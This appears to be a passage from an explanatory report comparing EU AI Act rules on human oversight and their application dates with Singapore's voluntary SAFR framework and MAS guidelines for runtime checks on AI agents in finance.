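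Article 14 mostly emphasizes people's ability to intervene rather than requiring them to approve every action, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. Both approaches have the same weakness, because a person who can stop a system may still notice the problem too late. Article 14 comes closest to requiring approval in its rule on remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

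Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety laws.

The rules apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

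The Act classifies systems mostly by their purpose. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). An agent that handles a shop's refunds would probably not count as high-risk, even if it had permission to delete the customer database.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published the framework *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with banks and technology companies in July 2026. It covers agents that might initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore. Software checks and records each proposed action before it runs. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* describes the possible outcomes as denying the action, escalating it, executing it automatically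 or observing it.

Treblle, a software company, lists five factors that SAFR uses to choose the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money involved, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. The first three help determine the avoidable loss in the decision rule, and an unusual action may be more likely to be a violation. Treblle notes that a bank can't recognise unusual behaviour unless it tracks normal behaviour. Records of harmless actions therefore help a bank decide which later actions to stop.

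SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, issued on 7 October 2026, have more authority. According to Digital Policy Alert, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Their requirements for oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later.

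From December 2027, a European bank whose agent assesses personal loans will need a system that keeps logs automatically and lets people override it. The bank will still have to decide which of the agent's actions should wait for a person's approval. SAFR offers a method for deciding this, but banks don't have to use it.
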